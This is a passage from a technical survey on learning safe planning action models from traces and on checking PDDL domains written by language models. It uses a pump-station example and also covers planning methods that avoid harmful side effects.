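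The test domains were also easy in another way. Aineto and Scala studied the original versions of four standard domains, two of which were also used in this experiment, and found that solutions to problems after the second added no new kinds of successful step. They gave the actions extra parameters to make learning harder, and the number of distinct steps rose by a factor of 10 to 30.

Juba and colleagues could stop at the right moment because they had the correct model for comparison. A user without that model would not know when to stop.

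### Incomplete observations

SAM requires each trace to show the whole state. *Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability* (Le, Juba and Stern, 2024) drops this requirement but still needs the recorded values to be correct. Its program, PI-SAM, applies SAM's rules to a fact only when the trace records that fact both before and after the action.

PI-SAM drops the closed-guard precondition only when the log records that the guard was open before a successful start and also records its state afterwards. The earlier value is enough to show that the guard doesn't have to be closed. But if the later value is missing, starting the pump might have closed the guard, and a model without the precondition could wrongly predict that it stays open.

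PI-SAM's plans are as reliable as SAM's, but it needs more traces. Let η be the minimum probability that the log records an irrelevant fact both before and after an action, in cases where the fact's value shows that it is irrelevant. The bound on the number of traces is then 1/η times as large. If the log randomly omits 30% of all values, η is 0.7², or 0.49, and the pump station's bound rises from 720 traces to 1,468. If the log always omits some fact, no safe learner can allow any action, because it can never rule out that the action depends on that fact.

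A second program, EPI-SAM, combines evidence that PI-SAM can't use. Suppose a fact is false before two consecutive actions and true after them, but its value in between is missing from the log. At least one of the actions must have made it true. An ordinary domain model can't express this, so EPI-SAM produces a conformant planning problem, whose solution has to work whichever action was responsible. Le and colleagues prove that no safe formulation based on the same traces can solve more problems. In their experiments, both programs often needed fewer traces than FAMA to learn useful models.

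### Quantities

*Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* extends SAM to preconditions such as "the inlet pressure is at least 2 bar". Its algorithm, N-SAM, assumes that numeric preconditions are linear inequalities and that effects are linear. It treats the quantities before each execution as a point. Linear inequalities describe a convex region, which means that if two points lie inside it, so does the line between them. N-SAM therefore allows the action anywhere in the convex hull of the recorded points, the smallest convex region that contains them all. If pressure is the only quantity and the pump has started at 3 and 5 bar, the model allows 4 bar but not 2.5. N-SAM learns the effects by linear regression.

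With *n* quantities, N-SAM forbids an action until it has at least *n* + 1 points that don't all lie in a flat space of lower dimension. An improved version, N-SAM\*, works within the lower-dimensional space that the points span, so it can use an action seen only once. In one example, the records of moving workers between farms contain three points in three dimensions, so N-SAM rejects the action, while N-SAM\* allows it in the recorded states and those between them.

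The safety guarantee assumes exact arithmetic and does not cover completeness. Even for a precondition as simple as *x* ≤ *y*, where both quantities vary, no safe learner is guaranteed to solve most problems after a given number of traces. For example, if the recorded points lie on a circle, each new point falls outside the convex hull of the earlier ones.

### Effects that depend on the situation or on chance

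Some effects occur only under certain conditions. Mordoch and colleagues give the example of a flu medicine that causes an allergic reaction in patients with a rare blood type. Their program, Conditional-SAM, keeps a list of possible conditions for each effect. Suppose the traces show a reaction in a patient who has both the rare blood type and asthma, and these are the only two possible conditions left. The learned model allows the treatment for patients who have both, predicting a reaction, and for patients who have neither, predicting none. It forbids the treatment for patients with only one of the two, unless they already have the reaction, because it can't predict whether they would react.

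The user must set a limit *n* on how many literals a condition can combine. For the pump station's three actions and five facts, with ε and δ at 5%, Mordoch and colleagues' bound is about 11,700 traces for *n* = 1 and 77,200 for *n* = 2. They also prove that the number of traces needed grows exponentially with *n* for every safe learner.

A nearly correct model can also be hard to plan with. In the CityCar and Briefcase domains, Conditional-SAM's models recognised at least 99% of the situations in which actions work, but planners solved only 25% and 16% of the test problems. On the rest, the planners ran out of time or memory rather than finding the problems unsolvable. Mordoch and colleagues attribute these failures to the complicated preconditions that Conditional-SAM produces. In three other domains, planners solved every problem.

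SAM+, which Juba and Stern introduced in 2022, handles actions with random outcomes by estimating a range for each outcome's probability. Its guarantee is weaker because individual executions can still fail, but with high probability, the ranges contain the true values and plans made with the model reach their goals almost as often as those in the traces.

### A cautious model and a permissive one

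SAM selects one model from the many that fit the traces. Aineto and Scala keep track of all of them, in a set called a version space in machine learning. Their algorithm, VSLAM, stores only the most cautious and the most permissive models, because every model in between also fits. VSLAM can use failures as well as successes. At the pump station, both failures happen with the pump off and no flow, and the preconditions of start-pump would develop as follows:

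| Evidence | Most cautious list | Most permissive lists | Lists that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two successful starts | valve open, guard closed, pump off, no flow | the empty list | 16 |
| Also a failure with the valve shut and the guard open | unchanged | valve open; or guard closed | 12 |
| Also a failure with the valve shut and the guard closed | unchanged | valve open | 8 |

The cautious end gives the same model as SAM. The permissive end gives a complete model, which includes every transition that might be possible in the real world. PDDL's simplest form can't express this model, which has to allow an action if any one of the permissive lists holds and predict several outcomes if the traces don't determine the effects. Aineto and Scala therefore use a planning formalism with alternative preconditions and non-deterministic effects.

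A plan from the sound model will work, and a problem that even the complete model can't solve has no solution. If only the complete model has a plan, the traces aren't enough to tell whether the problem is solvable, and an engineer can look for more evidence. Using both models would separate many of the 45 solvable problems in the earlier example from the 100 unsolvable ones.

Aineto and Scala tested how well each model classified recorded steps as possible or impossible in four domains. The complete model generally did better with few examples, but the sound model overtook it with more. The sound model had its clearest advantage in domains such as Blocks, where 882 attempted steps failed and 66 succeeded. Actions in these domains have strict preconditions, so the sound model's cautious starting assumptions are closer to correct.

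### When the guarantee breaks

SAM never restores a precondition it has removed, so one wrong record can break the guarantee. If a sensor wrongly reports the valve as shut in 1% of readings, a log of 500 successful starts has a 99.3% chance of containing at least one such error, which is enough for SAM to drop valve-open. Juba and colleagues think the method could tolerate random errors if every fact had the same error rate or the rates were known, but the model would then be safe only with high probability. They think safe learning is impossible when outcomes are random and the error rates are unknown and differ between facts. In that case, a real precondition that the sensor sometimes misreads looks the same as an irrelevant fact that is usually true.

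Failed actions can cause similar errors if the log records them as ordinary steps. Suppose an operator tries to start the pump with the valve shut, nothing happens, and the log lists start-pump with the same state before and after. SAM would treat the action as having succeeded with the valve shut, so it would drop the open-valve precondition. It would keep flow as an effect from the earlier traces, so its model would approve the plan [start-pump]. A simple check would catch this, because an effect already established for an action can't be absent after the action succeeds.

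An insufficient vocabulary is harder to detect. If the log has no term for the valve, SAM learns that start-pump needs a closed guard, a stopped pump and no flow. It then approves [close-guard, start-pump], which fails when the valve is shut. This is worse than having a term for the valve but no readings, because PI-SAM would then reject every plan that starts the pump.

VSLAM can sometimes reveal such problems, because no model fits the data if the same action succeeds and fails in states that look identical. Aineto and Scala describe this collapse of the version space as a sign that the data are noisy or that the real model is outside the range considered. The version space for preconditions can collapse only if the data include failed actions, because an empty list of preconditions fits every success.

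The version of SAM for action schemas also assumes that an action never uses the same object for two of its parameters, a condition called injective binding. If inspect(*x*, *y*) takes two valves, and inspect(V1, V1) marks V1 as checked in the log, the action might mark *x*, *y* or both. Juba and colleagues' extended version, E-SAM, handles this by splitting the action into variants. One variant applies only when both parameters are the same valve, and another only when both valves are already checked. If inspect(V1, V2) leaves V2 unchecked in a later trace, the action must mark *x*, and the variants are no longer needed. E-SAM's models are safe if the other assumptions hold, but the number of variants can grow exponentially. The 12-domain experiment included only domains with injective binding.

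### Caution or exploration

Learners that experiment make the opposite choice. Stern and Juba contrast their method with work by Walsh and Littman (2008), whose learner makes optimistic assumptions about preconditions and effects and discovers its mistakes when actions fail. Walsh and Littman limit the number of failures before the model becomes reliable, but this limit doesn't help if the first failure burns out the motor.

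Caution also limits later learning. If the pump station adopts SAM's model and runs only its plans, every new trace will show the guard closed before the pump starts. These traces can't show whether the pump would start with the guard open, so the model stays as restrictive as it was. Hwang and Won's controller had a similar problem with its overly restrictive repairs. New evidence has to come from people who act without the model or from deliberate experiments.

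Aineto and Scala suggest directing such experiments at cases where the cautious and permissive models disagree and the outcome is uncertain. For equipment that can't survive a failure, an engineer could run the experiments on a test rig and give SAM only the successful traces. The guarantee would then hold for the real machine as long as actions have the same preconditions and effects on both.

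## Domain models written by language models

SAM and the other learning programs need recorded executions, but a language model can draft a domain file from a few paragraphs of text. An engineer might write that operators at the pump station can open the valve, close the guard and start the pump, and then ask for the PDDL. If the text doesn't mention that the pump needs an open valve, the file will lack that precondition unless the language model adds it from general knowledge.

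Guan and colleagues tried this approach in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023). According to *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, they sent VAL's error messages back to the language model for correction, but people still had to judge the quality of the finished domains. Many later programs use automatic checks instead.

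### From a description to a plan

The usual pipeline has three steps:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and writes a domain file and a problem file.
2. A planner, often one called Fast Downward, searches for a plan.
3. A validator, usually VAL, checks the plan.

If a step fails, the program sends the error message to the language model, which edits the files and tries again. *Addressing the Challenges of Planning Language Generation* (Kagitha, Zhu and Zhang, 2025) calls this use of a language model "LLM-as-formalizer", in contrast to "LLM-as-planner", where the language model writes the plan itself. LLM-as-formalizer is attractive because a planner searches reliably through long sequences of actions and returns only plans that are valid in the generated model.

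### When the plan and the check share a model

In the third step, VAL often reads the same domain file as the planner. If that file omits the valve precondition, the planner returns [start-pump] and VAL accepts it. When they share a file, the check can fail only if one of the two programs has a bug, so passing it adds almost no information beyond the planner having found a plan.

*Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition of success for HALO, a program with 21 routines. Many of the routines prompt a language model to make one kind of repair, such as correcting the syntax or adding facts to the initial state. A small trained model picks the next routine, and the loop ends when VAL accepts a plan for the current files. HALO succeeded on 94.9% of the problems from PlanBench, 88.8% of a set of scheduling and travel problems, and 95.8% of a set of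 classical planning problems. Under that definition, these figures show how often HALO produced a plan that fits its own files, so a pump model without the valve precondition would count as a success.

Mangannavar and colleagues also used VAL to select HALO's training data, keeping only runs that ended with a plan VAL accepted. They describe the choices in those runs as "demonstrably correct". A language model then rated the runs they kept, partly on the quality of the final plan. These ratings could help remove some implausible plans from the training data, but they don't change how success was measured.

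Other researchers avoid the circularity by testing the plan against a second model that the language model hasn't seen. Kagitha and colleagues use the original domain and problem files from the International Planning Competition. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) runs each plan in a simulated environment that its program can't access while writing the files.

A reference domain is also a model, so it may have omissions too, like the missing load limit in LOAD-TRUCK. But comparing the generated file with it still reveals omissions in the file that the reference doesn't share.

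Comparing the two can require translation, because the generated actions may have different parameters. One file might describe a move by its start and destination, and the other by its destination alone. Laule and colleagues use a language model to translate the plans. When they tested it on plans known to be correct, 98.1% still worked after translation, so translation errors could account for about two failures in their 106 test problems.

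### What each measure can detect

Suppose the generated pump model is correct except that start-pump doesn't require valve-open. The common measures respond to this omission in different ways:

| Measure | Definition | Response to the omission |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic accuracy | Share of problems whose files the planner accepts without a syntax error | None |
| Planner success | Share of problems for which the planner finds a plan | None, or an increase |
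| Semantic accuracy | Share of problems for which the planner finds a plan that is also correct in the reference domain | Falls when a plan relies on the omission |
| Heuristic domain equivalence (HDE) | Average agreement between the two domains about each other's plans | Falls when the generated domain's plans fail in the reference |

HDE tests plans in both directions. For each problem, *P* is a sample of plans from the reference domain and *P*′ a sample from the generated domain. The score is

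HDE = ½ (share of *P* valid in the generated domain + share of *P*′ valid in the reference domain)

The second share counts as zero if the generated domain has no plan. In *Model Space Reasoning*, each score comes from five test problems, with up to 100 reference plans per problem. A low first share suggests that the generated domain is too restrictive, and a low second share suggests that it is too permissive.

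For the goal {flow}, suppose the samples are all plans of at most two steps. The reference pump model has one such plan, [open-valve, start-pump], which is also valid in the generated model, so the first share is 1. The generated model has six, and only that one works in the reference, so the second share is 1/6. HDE is the average, 7/12, or about 58%. Semantic accuracy on the same problem is zero if the planner returns the shortest plan, [start-pump]. HDE can be 50% even if every plan sampled from the generated domain fails in the reference.

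### How often the plan is correct

The next table gives results from 2026. The first five rows come from Laule and colleagues, who tested 106 problems in four domains: Elevator, Hanoi, Satellite, and Ring and Peg. The last three come from *PDDL-ART*, in which Kamale and Berenson (2026) ran each program ten times on six simulated robot tasks in engine maintenance and cooking. They counted a plan as correct if its execution matched the demonstrated task.

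| Program and language model | Plan found | Plan correct | Share of found plans that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder, DeepSeek v4 Flash | 104 of 106 | 95 | 9% |
| PDDLCoder, Gemma 4 31b | 96 of 106 | 65 | 32% |
| PDDLCoder, gpt-oss-120b | 77 of 106 | 56 | 27% |
| PDDLCoder, Qwen 3.6 35b | 60 of 106 | 11 | 82% |
| NL2Plan, DeepSeek v4 Flash | 67 of 106 | 48 | 28% |
| NL2Plan, o3 | 28 of 60 | 4 | 86% |
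| PDDL-ART without corrections, o3 | 41 of 60 | 17 | 59% |
| PDDL-ART with all corrections, GPT-5.5 | 57 of 60 | 56 | 2% |

The best programs produce few wrong plans, but the share of wrong plans varies so much that the number of plans found doesn't reliably predict the number that work. In one of the robot tasks, changing an oil filter, o3 wrote files that yielded a plan in all ten trials, but none of the plans was correct. The two NL2Plan rows aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differ. NL2Plan also works from text alone, whereas PDDL-ART receives images and a recorded demonstration.

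Once the files parse, the planner returns a wrong plan more often than it finds no plan. In the four PDDLCoder rows, it found no plan for 1 to 3 problems per language model and a wrong plan for 9 to 49.

Correct syntax is an even weaker sign of a correct model. In 2025, Kagitha and colleagues restricted Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct to writing only grammatical PDDL for Blocksworld, a domain about stacking blocks. Every file parsed, but 98% had semantic errors. The newer Qwen-3 32B, without this restriction, had a semantic accuracy of 7% in Blocksworld and 57% in Logistics, with 100 problems in each. Adding an introduction to PDDL to the prompt changed these figures to 23% and 54%.

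### Repairing only what the planner rejects

A parser error identifies a line to correct, but when a problem is unsolvable, the planner may report only that no plan exists. PDDLCoder therefore extracts further details from Fast Downward's output, such as the number of actions whose preconditions can never hold. A missing precondition usually causes neither a parser error nor an unsolvable problem.

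A loop that repairs only unsolvable models is therefore likely to favour permissive errors, for two reasons. First, in domains with positive preconditions and goals, omitting a precondition can't remove a plan, so the omission never triggers a repair. Second, the loop ends once the planner finds a plan, even if the repair made the model too permissive. If open-valve lacks its effect, deleting the valve precondition from start-pump ends the loop just as adding the effect does. The language model may well choose the right edit because it can read the description, but the planner's response doesn't show whether it did.

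An experiment by Laule and colleagues allows a partial test of this argument. They ran PDDLCoder with DeepSeek v4 Flash and different sets of tools on the same 106 problems:

| Tools available | Invalid files | No plan | Wrong plan | Correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File editing only | 12 | 7 | 19 | 68 |
| File editing, syntax checks and planner | 3 | 2 | 28 | 73 |
| All of these, and a review of the plan by a language model | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |

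With the syntax checks and the planner, the number of problems with a plan rose from 87 to 101, and the number with a correct plan rose from 68 to 73. The share of found plans that worked fell from 78% to 72%. The tools were still useful because they produced five more correct plans, but they also produced nine more wrong plans that a circular check would have accepted.

The figures are consistent with the argument, but they don't prove that the repairs made models more permissive. Some files may have lacked a precondition from the start, and correcting their syntax may only have allowed the planner to find a bad plan. The experiment also doesn't separate syntax repairs from repairs of unsolvable models, and each setting had only one run.

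The first stage of Kamale and Berenson's PDDL-ART corrects syntax errors and unsolvable problems. It also compares the initial state with an image and the plan with the task description. With o3, this stage raised the number of wrong plans from 24 to 28 and correct plans from 17 to 25. With GPT-5.5, it reduced wrong plans from 16 to 12. The second stage executes the plan and compares each action's preconditions and effects with the demonstration. It reduced wrong plans to 7 with o3 and to 1 with GPT-5.5.

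PDDL-ART also looks for valid plans that are suspicious because they contain no actions. When a robot changes engine oil, the oil cap is fastened at the start and again at the end. If the goal is only that the cap is fastened, the empty plan is valid. The model needs an extra fact, such as "the cap has been opened once", so that a valid plan has to include the work. Without corrections, o3's files led to an empty plan in four of ten trials of a task that involves removing and replacing the cap.

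HALO can't test the argument, because its measure of success misses the same errors as its repair loop. One of its routines suggests missing initial facts from the task description. If it wrongly adds valve-open, VAL accepts [start-pump] even when the action has the right precondition. The risk is greater when a language model has to guess the facts. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that language models treated probabilistic hints about a building's layout nearly as facts when they wrote PDDL files.

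In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the domain file is given and the language model writes only the problem file. When the planner finds no plan, the program prompts the language model for a small correction, for up to five rounds. One typical error is a missing road between two places in Logistics. Adding the road makes the delivery possible, but the planner would also find a plan if the language model added a road that doesn't exist.

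The training method has a similar bias. Jiang and colleagues train the language model to prefer the correct problem file over damaged versions, which are either unsolvable or have a much worse plan. A file with an invented road may have a better plan than the correct file, so it may not meet either of the described criteria for a bad example.

The paper's evaluation compares plans with a reference, and agreement rose slightly with repair, from 80.1% to 81.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. That increase would count against the argument, but the figures are hard to interpret because, by the paper's definitions, agreement can't exceed the share of all test problems that have a plan. That share works out at about 69% for this model after repair.

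### Known good plans and landmarks

Feedback can also come from plans that are known to work. One method in *Model Space Reasoning* uses VAL to check these plans against the generated domain. If VAL rejects a plan, the language model receives the reason and revises the domain, and this repeats until every plan passes. As with the repair of existing domain files, when preconditions and goals are positive, these plans can expose only errors that make the domain too restrictive, so they can't reveal a missing precondition, an extra add effect or a missing delete effect.

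A second method uses landmarks. A disjunctive action landmark is a set of actions, at least one of which must appear in every plan for a problem. At the pump station, {open-valve} is a landmark for the goal {flow}. The program computes landmarks from the reference domain, runs a planner on the generated domain, and flags any plan that omits every action in a landmark. It would flag [start-pump], which never opens the valve, and the language model could then add the missing precondition.

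Landmarks don't specify an order, however. If the goal is {flow, valve-open}, the plan [start-pump, open-valve] contains every required action but fails at the first step. The method also requires someone who knows the landmarks, though an operator who has never written PDDL could probably supply one by saying that starting the pump always involves opening the valve.

The table shows average HDE scores over eight domains, with 20 runs for each domain and language model. In each round, the program sends one randomly chosen message to the language model.

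| Feedback | deepseek-chat | gpt-5-nano | gpt-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 46% | 54% |
| Known good plans | 47% | 58% | 64% |
| Landmarks | 48% | 61% | 71% |
| Both | 45% | 61% | 67% |

Landmarks did slightly better than good plans on average, but the results differed by domain. With gpt-5-mini, landmarks raised the score in the flow domain from 42% to 87%, while good plans raised it only to 45%. In the hiking domain, good plans reached 90% and landmarks 78%.

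A variant of each method tries several messages and continues from the most promising domain. It ranks domains partly by how many known good plans they reject, and stops when they reject none. A permissive domain does well on that test, which may be why this search lowered gpt-5-mini's landmark score in flow from 87% to 65%. In the checkers domain, gpt-5-nano averaged exactly 50% with both kinds of feedback and search, with a standard error of zero. The simplest explanation is that the generated domains accepted every reference plan, while none of the plans generated from them worked. This is a guess, because the published averages don't separate these two results.

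With both kinds of feedback and search, gpt-5-mini produced a domain model with a perfect score at least once for each of the eight domains. But even the best combination of language model and feedback achieved a perfect score in only 46 of 160 runs. A user without a reference domain could not easily identify those runs.

### Conditions that the description leaves out

Language models can sometimes supply a missing condition from common sense. Bachner and Gamliel (2025), in *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals*, removed the action start-microwave from a kitchen domain where the goal was a hot bowl of soup on the counter. The action that heats the soup, wait-finish, requires the microwave to be on, and no remaining action could switch it on. The planner Fast Downward found no plan. The researchers then gave the domain to Claude 4.5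 Sonnet with a general request to look for missing actions and preconditions that nothing could satisfy. It identified the blocked precondition and proposed a new action, turn-on-microwave, and a plan that used it.

The case shows that a language model can explain why a problem is unsolvable, which Fast Downward did not do. It doesn't show that a language model can find an omitted precondition, because the domain model already required the microwave to be on. If Bachner and Gamliel had removed that precondition instead of the action, the planner could have returned a plan that involved waiting for the soup to heat in a microwave that was off.

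When the planner does solve a problem, their program has the language model review the plan. In their example, a robot fetches a beer from a fridge, opens the beer and puts it on the table. The planners' seven-step plans leave the fridge open, and the language model adds a step to close it. The review prompt covers unstated goals, such as not leaving a mess, but not whether the actions will work. The published algorithm stores and returns the revised plan without checking it again. The microwave and beer examples each cover a single task, so they show what can happen but not how often.

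PDDLCoder provides stronger evidence from the Ring and Peg domain, in which a robot arm moves coloured rings to pegs of the same colour. The description includes the rule that the arm must go to a peg before picking up a ring there, but omits the rule that it can't take a ring from underneath another one. Language models often leave the second rule out of the PDDL preconditions, and the planner then produces plans that take rings from the bottom of a stack. Neither the parser nor the planner reports an error.

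To catch such plans, PDDLCoder gives a language model the plan and the text description, but not the PDDL files. The review can reveal that another ring is in the way, and PDDLCoder then corrects the domain model. With DeepSeek v4 Flash, this review raised correct plans in Ring and Peg from 12 of 30 to 28 of 30. Laule and colleagues created Ring and Peg for this test and say that, to their knowledge, it wasn't public beforehand, so the language model is unlikely to have memorised a correct version.

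DeepSeek also solved 29 of the 30 problems when it wrote the plans without PDDL. It evidently accounted for stacked rings when choosing moves, but when writing PDDL it often left out the precondition that any ring on top must be moved first. A person explaining how to move the rings may also leave this out because it seems too obvious to mention. A planner doesn't infer the missing restriction and may use any move that the file allows.

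Correct plans in Hanoi fell from 17 of 20 to 15 when PDDLCoder included the review, although a difference of two could be chance. Laule and colleagues also report that Gemma 4 31b often missed problems in its plans. The reviewer checks only the current plan, so an omission that doesn't affect that plan can remain in the domain file and cause a failure on another problem.

### What LLM-Modulo guarantees

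In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati and colleagues propose that a language model should suggest plans and external critics should test them. The critics' objections go back to the language model until every critic accepts the plan. If each critic accepts only plans that meet its requirement, every plan the system returns meets all the requirements, however unreliable the language model is. This is the framework's soundness claim, which doesn't guarantee that the language model will ever suggest an acceptable plan.

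When the critic is VAL, a plan must be valid relative to a domain model M. The soundness claim therefore covers mistakes in the plan, such as an action whose listed precondition is false, but not mistakes in M. A returned plan is certain to work in the world only if validity in M implies validity in the real model M\*, as it does when M is a safe action model. An engineer who has tested M may have good reason to trust it, but the soundness claim gives no reason to trust a model written by a language model.

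Unlike a planner that minimises cost, a language model might suggest [open-valve, start-pump] even with the flawed pump model, because opening the valve first is common sense. That plan works, but VAL would also have accepted [start-pump]. A language model can also act as a critic, as in PDDLCoder, and might reject [start-pump] when VAL accepts it. But it can miss an omission or reject a good plan, so its approval does not guarantee that a plan will work.

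## Missing preconditions that protect people and property

SAM's guarantee covers only execution. A safe action model can correctly predict an injury and still allow the action that causes it. Mordoch and colleagues' definition of a safe action model doesn't rule out giving their example flu medicine to patients who would have an allergic reaction, although they write that a safe model would never permit this. The real model M\* trivially meets the definition because it matches itself, and it allows a doctor to give the medicine to anyone, with the reaction as a predicted effect.

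Mordoch and colleagues call such a model "safe" partly because any ordinary safety rule that a planner enforces during planning will also hold in execution, since the predicted and real states agree after every step. For example, if the planner rejects every plan that passes through a state with an allergic reaction, no plan it returns will cause one. Someone must still supply the rule, and the model must include a fact that represents the reaction.

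### Harm without a failed action

A monitor can detect a start that fails because the valve is shut, but a start with the guard open produces every predicted effect. Guard-closed is not a precondition in M\*, so a learner that recovers M\* perfectly will leave it out.

Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, survey the undesired effects that actions can have alongside their intended ones. They note that side effects are relatively easy to identify when they stop a system from completing its task, but the others are typically hard to identify at design time. A self-driving car that speeds through a puddle and soaks a pedestrian still arrives on time. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, a problem that emerged only after the product reached Asia.

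Better sensors don't solve this. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that a robot may observe a scratch it has made on a wall without any information that people dislike scratches. Likewise, the pump station's log can record that the guard is open while the pump is running, but those two facts don't show that the combination is dangerous.

### A third start at the pump station

In both traces that SAM learned from, the operator closed the guard before starting the pump, so SAM kept guard-closed as a precondition. Suppose the log gains a third trace, in which an operator opens the valve and starts the pump with the guard open. The pump runs and nobody gets hurt, so SAM drops guard-closed from the preconditions.

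The shortest plan for {flow} in the learned model has changed from [open-valve, close-guard, start-pump] to [open-valve, start-pump], which leaves the belt exposed. Yet the model has improved by the usual measures. When the pump is off, its recall for start-pump rises from 50% to 100% because it now also allows starts with the valve and the guard both open, and its precision stays at 100%.

More data makes losing the guard condition more likely. If operators leave the guard open in one start out of 1,000, the probability that the condition remains after a log of 500 starts is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, and after 5,000 starts it is 0.7%. A real precondition such as valve-open remains after any number of accurate records.

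The table compares this learner with three others:

| Learner and evidence | What start-pump requires | Shortest plan for {flow} |
|---|---|---|
| SAM, guarded starts only | valve open, guard closed, pump off, no flow | [open-valve, close-guard, start-pump] |
| SAM, with the third trace | valve open, pump off, no flow | [open-valve, start-pump] |
| A learner that experiments | valve open | [open-valve, start-pump] |
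| SAM, no fact for the guard | valve open, pump off, no flow | [open-valve, start-pump] |

In the first row, SAM has no information about the belt but still keeps the guard condition. An engineer who later removes unnecessary conditions from the model could easily remove this one too.

Learning by experiment makes the problem worse. OHCAM, for example, favours actions whose outcomes its hypotheses predict differently, so it tends to test starting the belt without the guard. The test leaves the belt exposed, and if the belt starts, that counts as evidence that the guard isn't a precondition. The learner in the last row can't represent the precondition, because guarded and unguarded starts look identical in its log.

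### Forbidden states

An engineer who knows about the belt can state the rule directly. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, study planning with a formula φ that must be false throughout the plan. For the pump station, φ could be

pump-on ∧ ¬guard-closed

which means that the pump is on and the guard is not closed. With this rule, the shortest plan in SAM's model after the third trace is again the three-step one.

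A rule about states is stronger than restoring guard-closed as a precondition of start-pump. The precondition applies only when the pump starts, so if the station also had an action that opened the guard, a plan could use it while the belt was moving. Adding guard-closed to the goal is weaker than either, because in M\* the plan [open-valve, start-pump, close-guard] reaches the goal {flow, guard-closed} even though the belt runs uncovered until the last step.

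The simplest way to enforce φ is to discard each forbidden state when the search reaches it. The search can still waste time on states from which every route to the goal passes through a forbidden state. If the guard could close only while the valve was shut, for instance, opening the valve first would leave no permitted way to start the pump. Steinmetz and colleagues developed methods that recognise such dead ends earlier, partly by learning from the search. In a large experiment, these methods often did better than both simple discarding and translating the rule into an ordinary planning problem.

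The planner applies φ to predicted states, so the protection depends on the model's accuracy. If M wrongly lists guard-closed as an effect of open-valve, the plan [open-valve, start-pump] passes the check even though the belt is still exposed. A safe action model rules out this error.

The rule also depends on what people think of and what the model can express. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022), argue that learning can increase this risk. People who build a model by hand for a particular goal have to think about the part of the world it describes. Someone who writes a goal for a learned model may not know which facts the model contains or what they refer to, and may expect the planner to apply common sense. But a learned model with a large vocabulary may also contain facts that its user never considered, and a planner could check those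 facts for unwanted changes.

### Minimising side effects

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), propose several ways to do this without a list of forbidden states. The simplest is to change as few facts as possible apart from those in the goal. They translate this into ordinary planning with action costs:

1. The planner finds actions that reach the original goal.
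2. It then takes a special "end" action, after which the original actions are no longer available.
3. For each fact outside the goal, it must take an extra action that records whether the fact has changed since the start. Recording "unchanged" is free and recording "changed" costs 1. The preconditions of these actions permit only the true answer.

The lowest-cost plan is therefore the one with the fewest side effects. At the pump station, [open-valve, start-pump] changes valve-open and pump-on, at a cost of 2. Closing the guard changes a third fact and raises the cost to 3, so the method selects the plan that leaves the guard open. The method treats the starting state as harmless, but here the precaution requires changing that state.

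Klassen and colleagues also count how many goals a plan stops others from achieving. In one of their examples, a robot truck leaks oil on every square it visits, and animals can't cross the oil. The shortest route to a factory changes 17 facts outside the goal and blocks all three of the animals' goals. A plan that minimises changes alters only 13 facts but still blocks all three goals. When the planner minimises blocked goals instead, the truck cleans some squares and blocks only one goal. This search takes 38 seconds, compared with 0.5 for ordinary planning.

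Another version checks whether other people's plans still work. Suppose a cleaner plans to sweep beside the belt, which the model allows only while the belt is covered or stopped. Starting the belt unguarded makes that plan fail, which counts as a side effect. If the cleaner could close the guard first, the floor could still be swept, so counting blocked goals would miss the problem. Both versions require someone to list the cleaner among the people affected and describe the danger in the model. The paper gives the same limitation for another example, a robot near a vase, where the model must distinguish a broken vase from an intact one.

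### Asking people and labelling mistakes

People can also tell the system which changes matter. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a 2018 method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh that treats every doubtful feature as locked, meaning the system may not change it. If the system can reach its goal without changing a locked feature, it goes ahead. Otherwise it asks a person which ones it may change. At the pump station, it would ask about the valve, get permission to change it, and leave the guard open because the guard's position is also locked. To catch this hazard, the method would need a separate feature such as "belt exposed", which becomes true when the pump runs without the guard.

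Feedback on actions can penalize harm that the task doesn't reveal. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) tests this with a simulated robot that pushes a box across a 15 × 15 grid, where pushing the box over a rug dirties the rug. The robot's state includes the surface type, so the robot can learn to associate the penalty with the rug.

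Having a person approve or reject randomly chosen actions reduced the harm substantially after 500 samples, provided the person also rejected actions that did only mild damage. Corrections during a run needed fewer samples but required constant supervision. Silence also counts as approval with this method, so a supervisor who overlooks an open guard approves it. Demonstrations of correct behaviour were less reliable, even when the robot received more of them, because they contained too few examples of what to avoid. Exploration worked only because the simulator sent a penalty signal, which the pump doesn't send.

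A labelled mistake can be more informative than many careful runs. Suppose an engineer marks the third trace as a forbidden start and gives it to VSLAM as a failure, along with the two guarded starts. Sixteen lists of preconditions fit the guarded starts. Of the conditions in those lists, only guard-closed was false in the forbidden start, so the eight lists that remain all contain it. SAM can't use failures, so the engineer can only remove the trace from its data, and a single unguarded start that nobody notices will still delete the condition. With VSLAM, an unlabelled unguarded start in otherwise the same state would contradict the labelled one, and no list would fit both. The same contradiction would arise if the log had no fact for the guard, which would at least reveal that something was missing.

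A planner with a learned penalty may still leave the guard open. The method tested on the box-pushing robot puts the task first, and the user sets a slack, which is how much worse task performance may become in order to avoid harm. Closing the guard lengthens the plan from two actions to three, so the planner leaves it open unless the slack is at least one action. Saisubramanian and colleagues intend the method for side effects that are undesirable but not critical to safety, so a belt that can injure someone calls for a strict rule instead.

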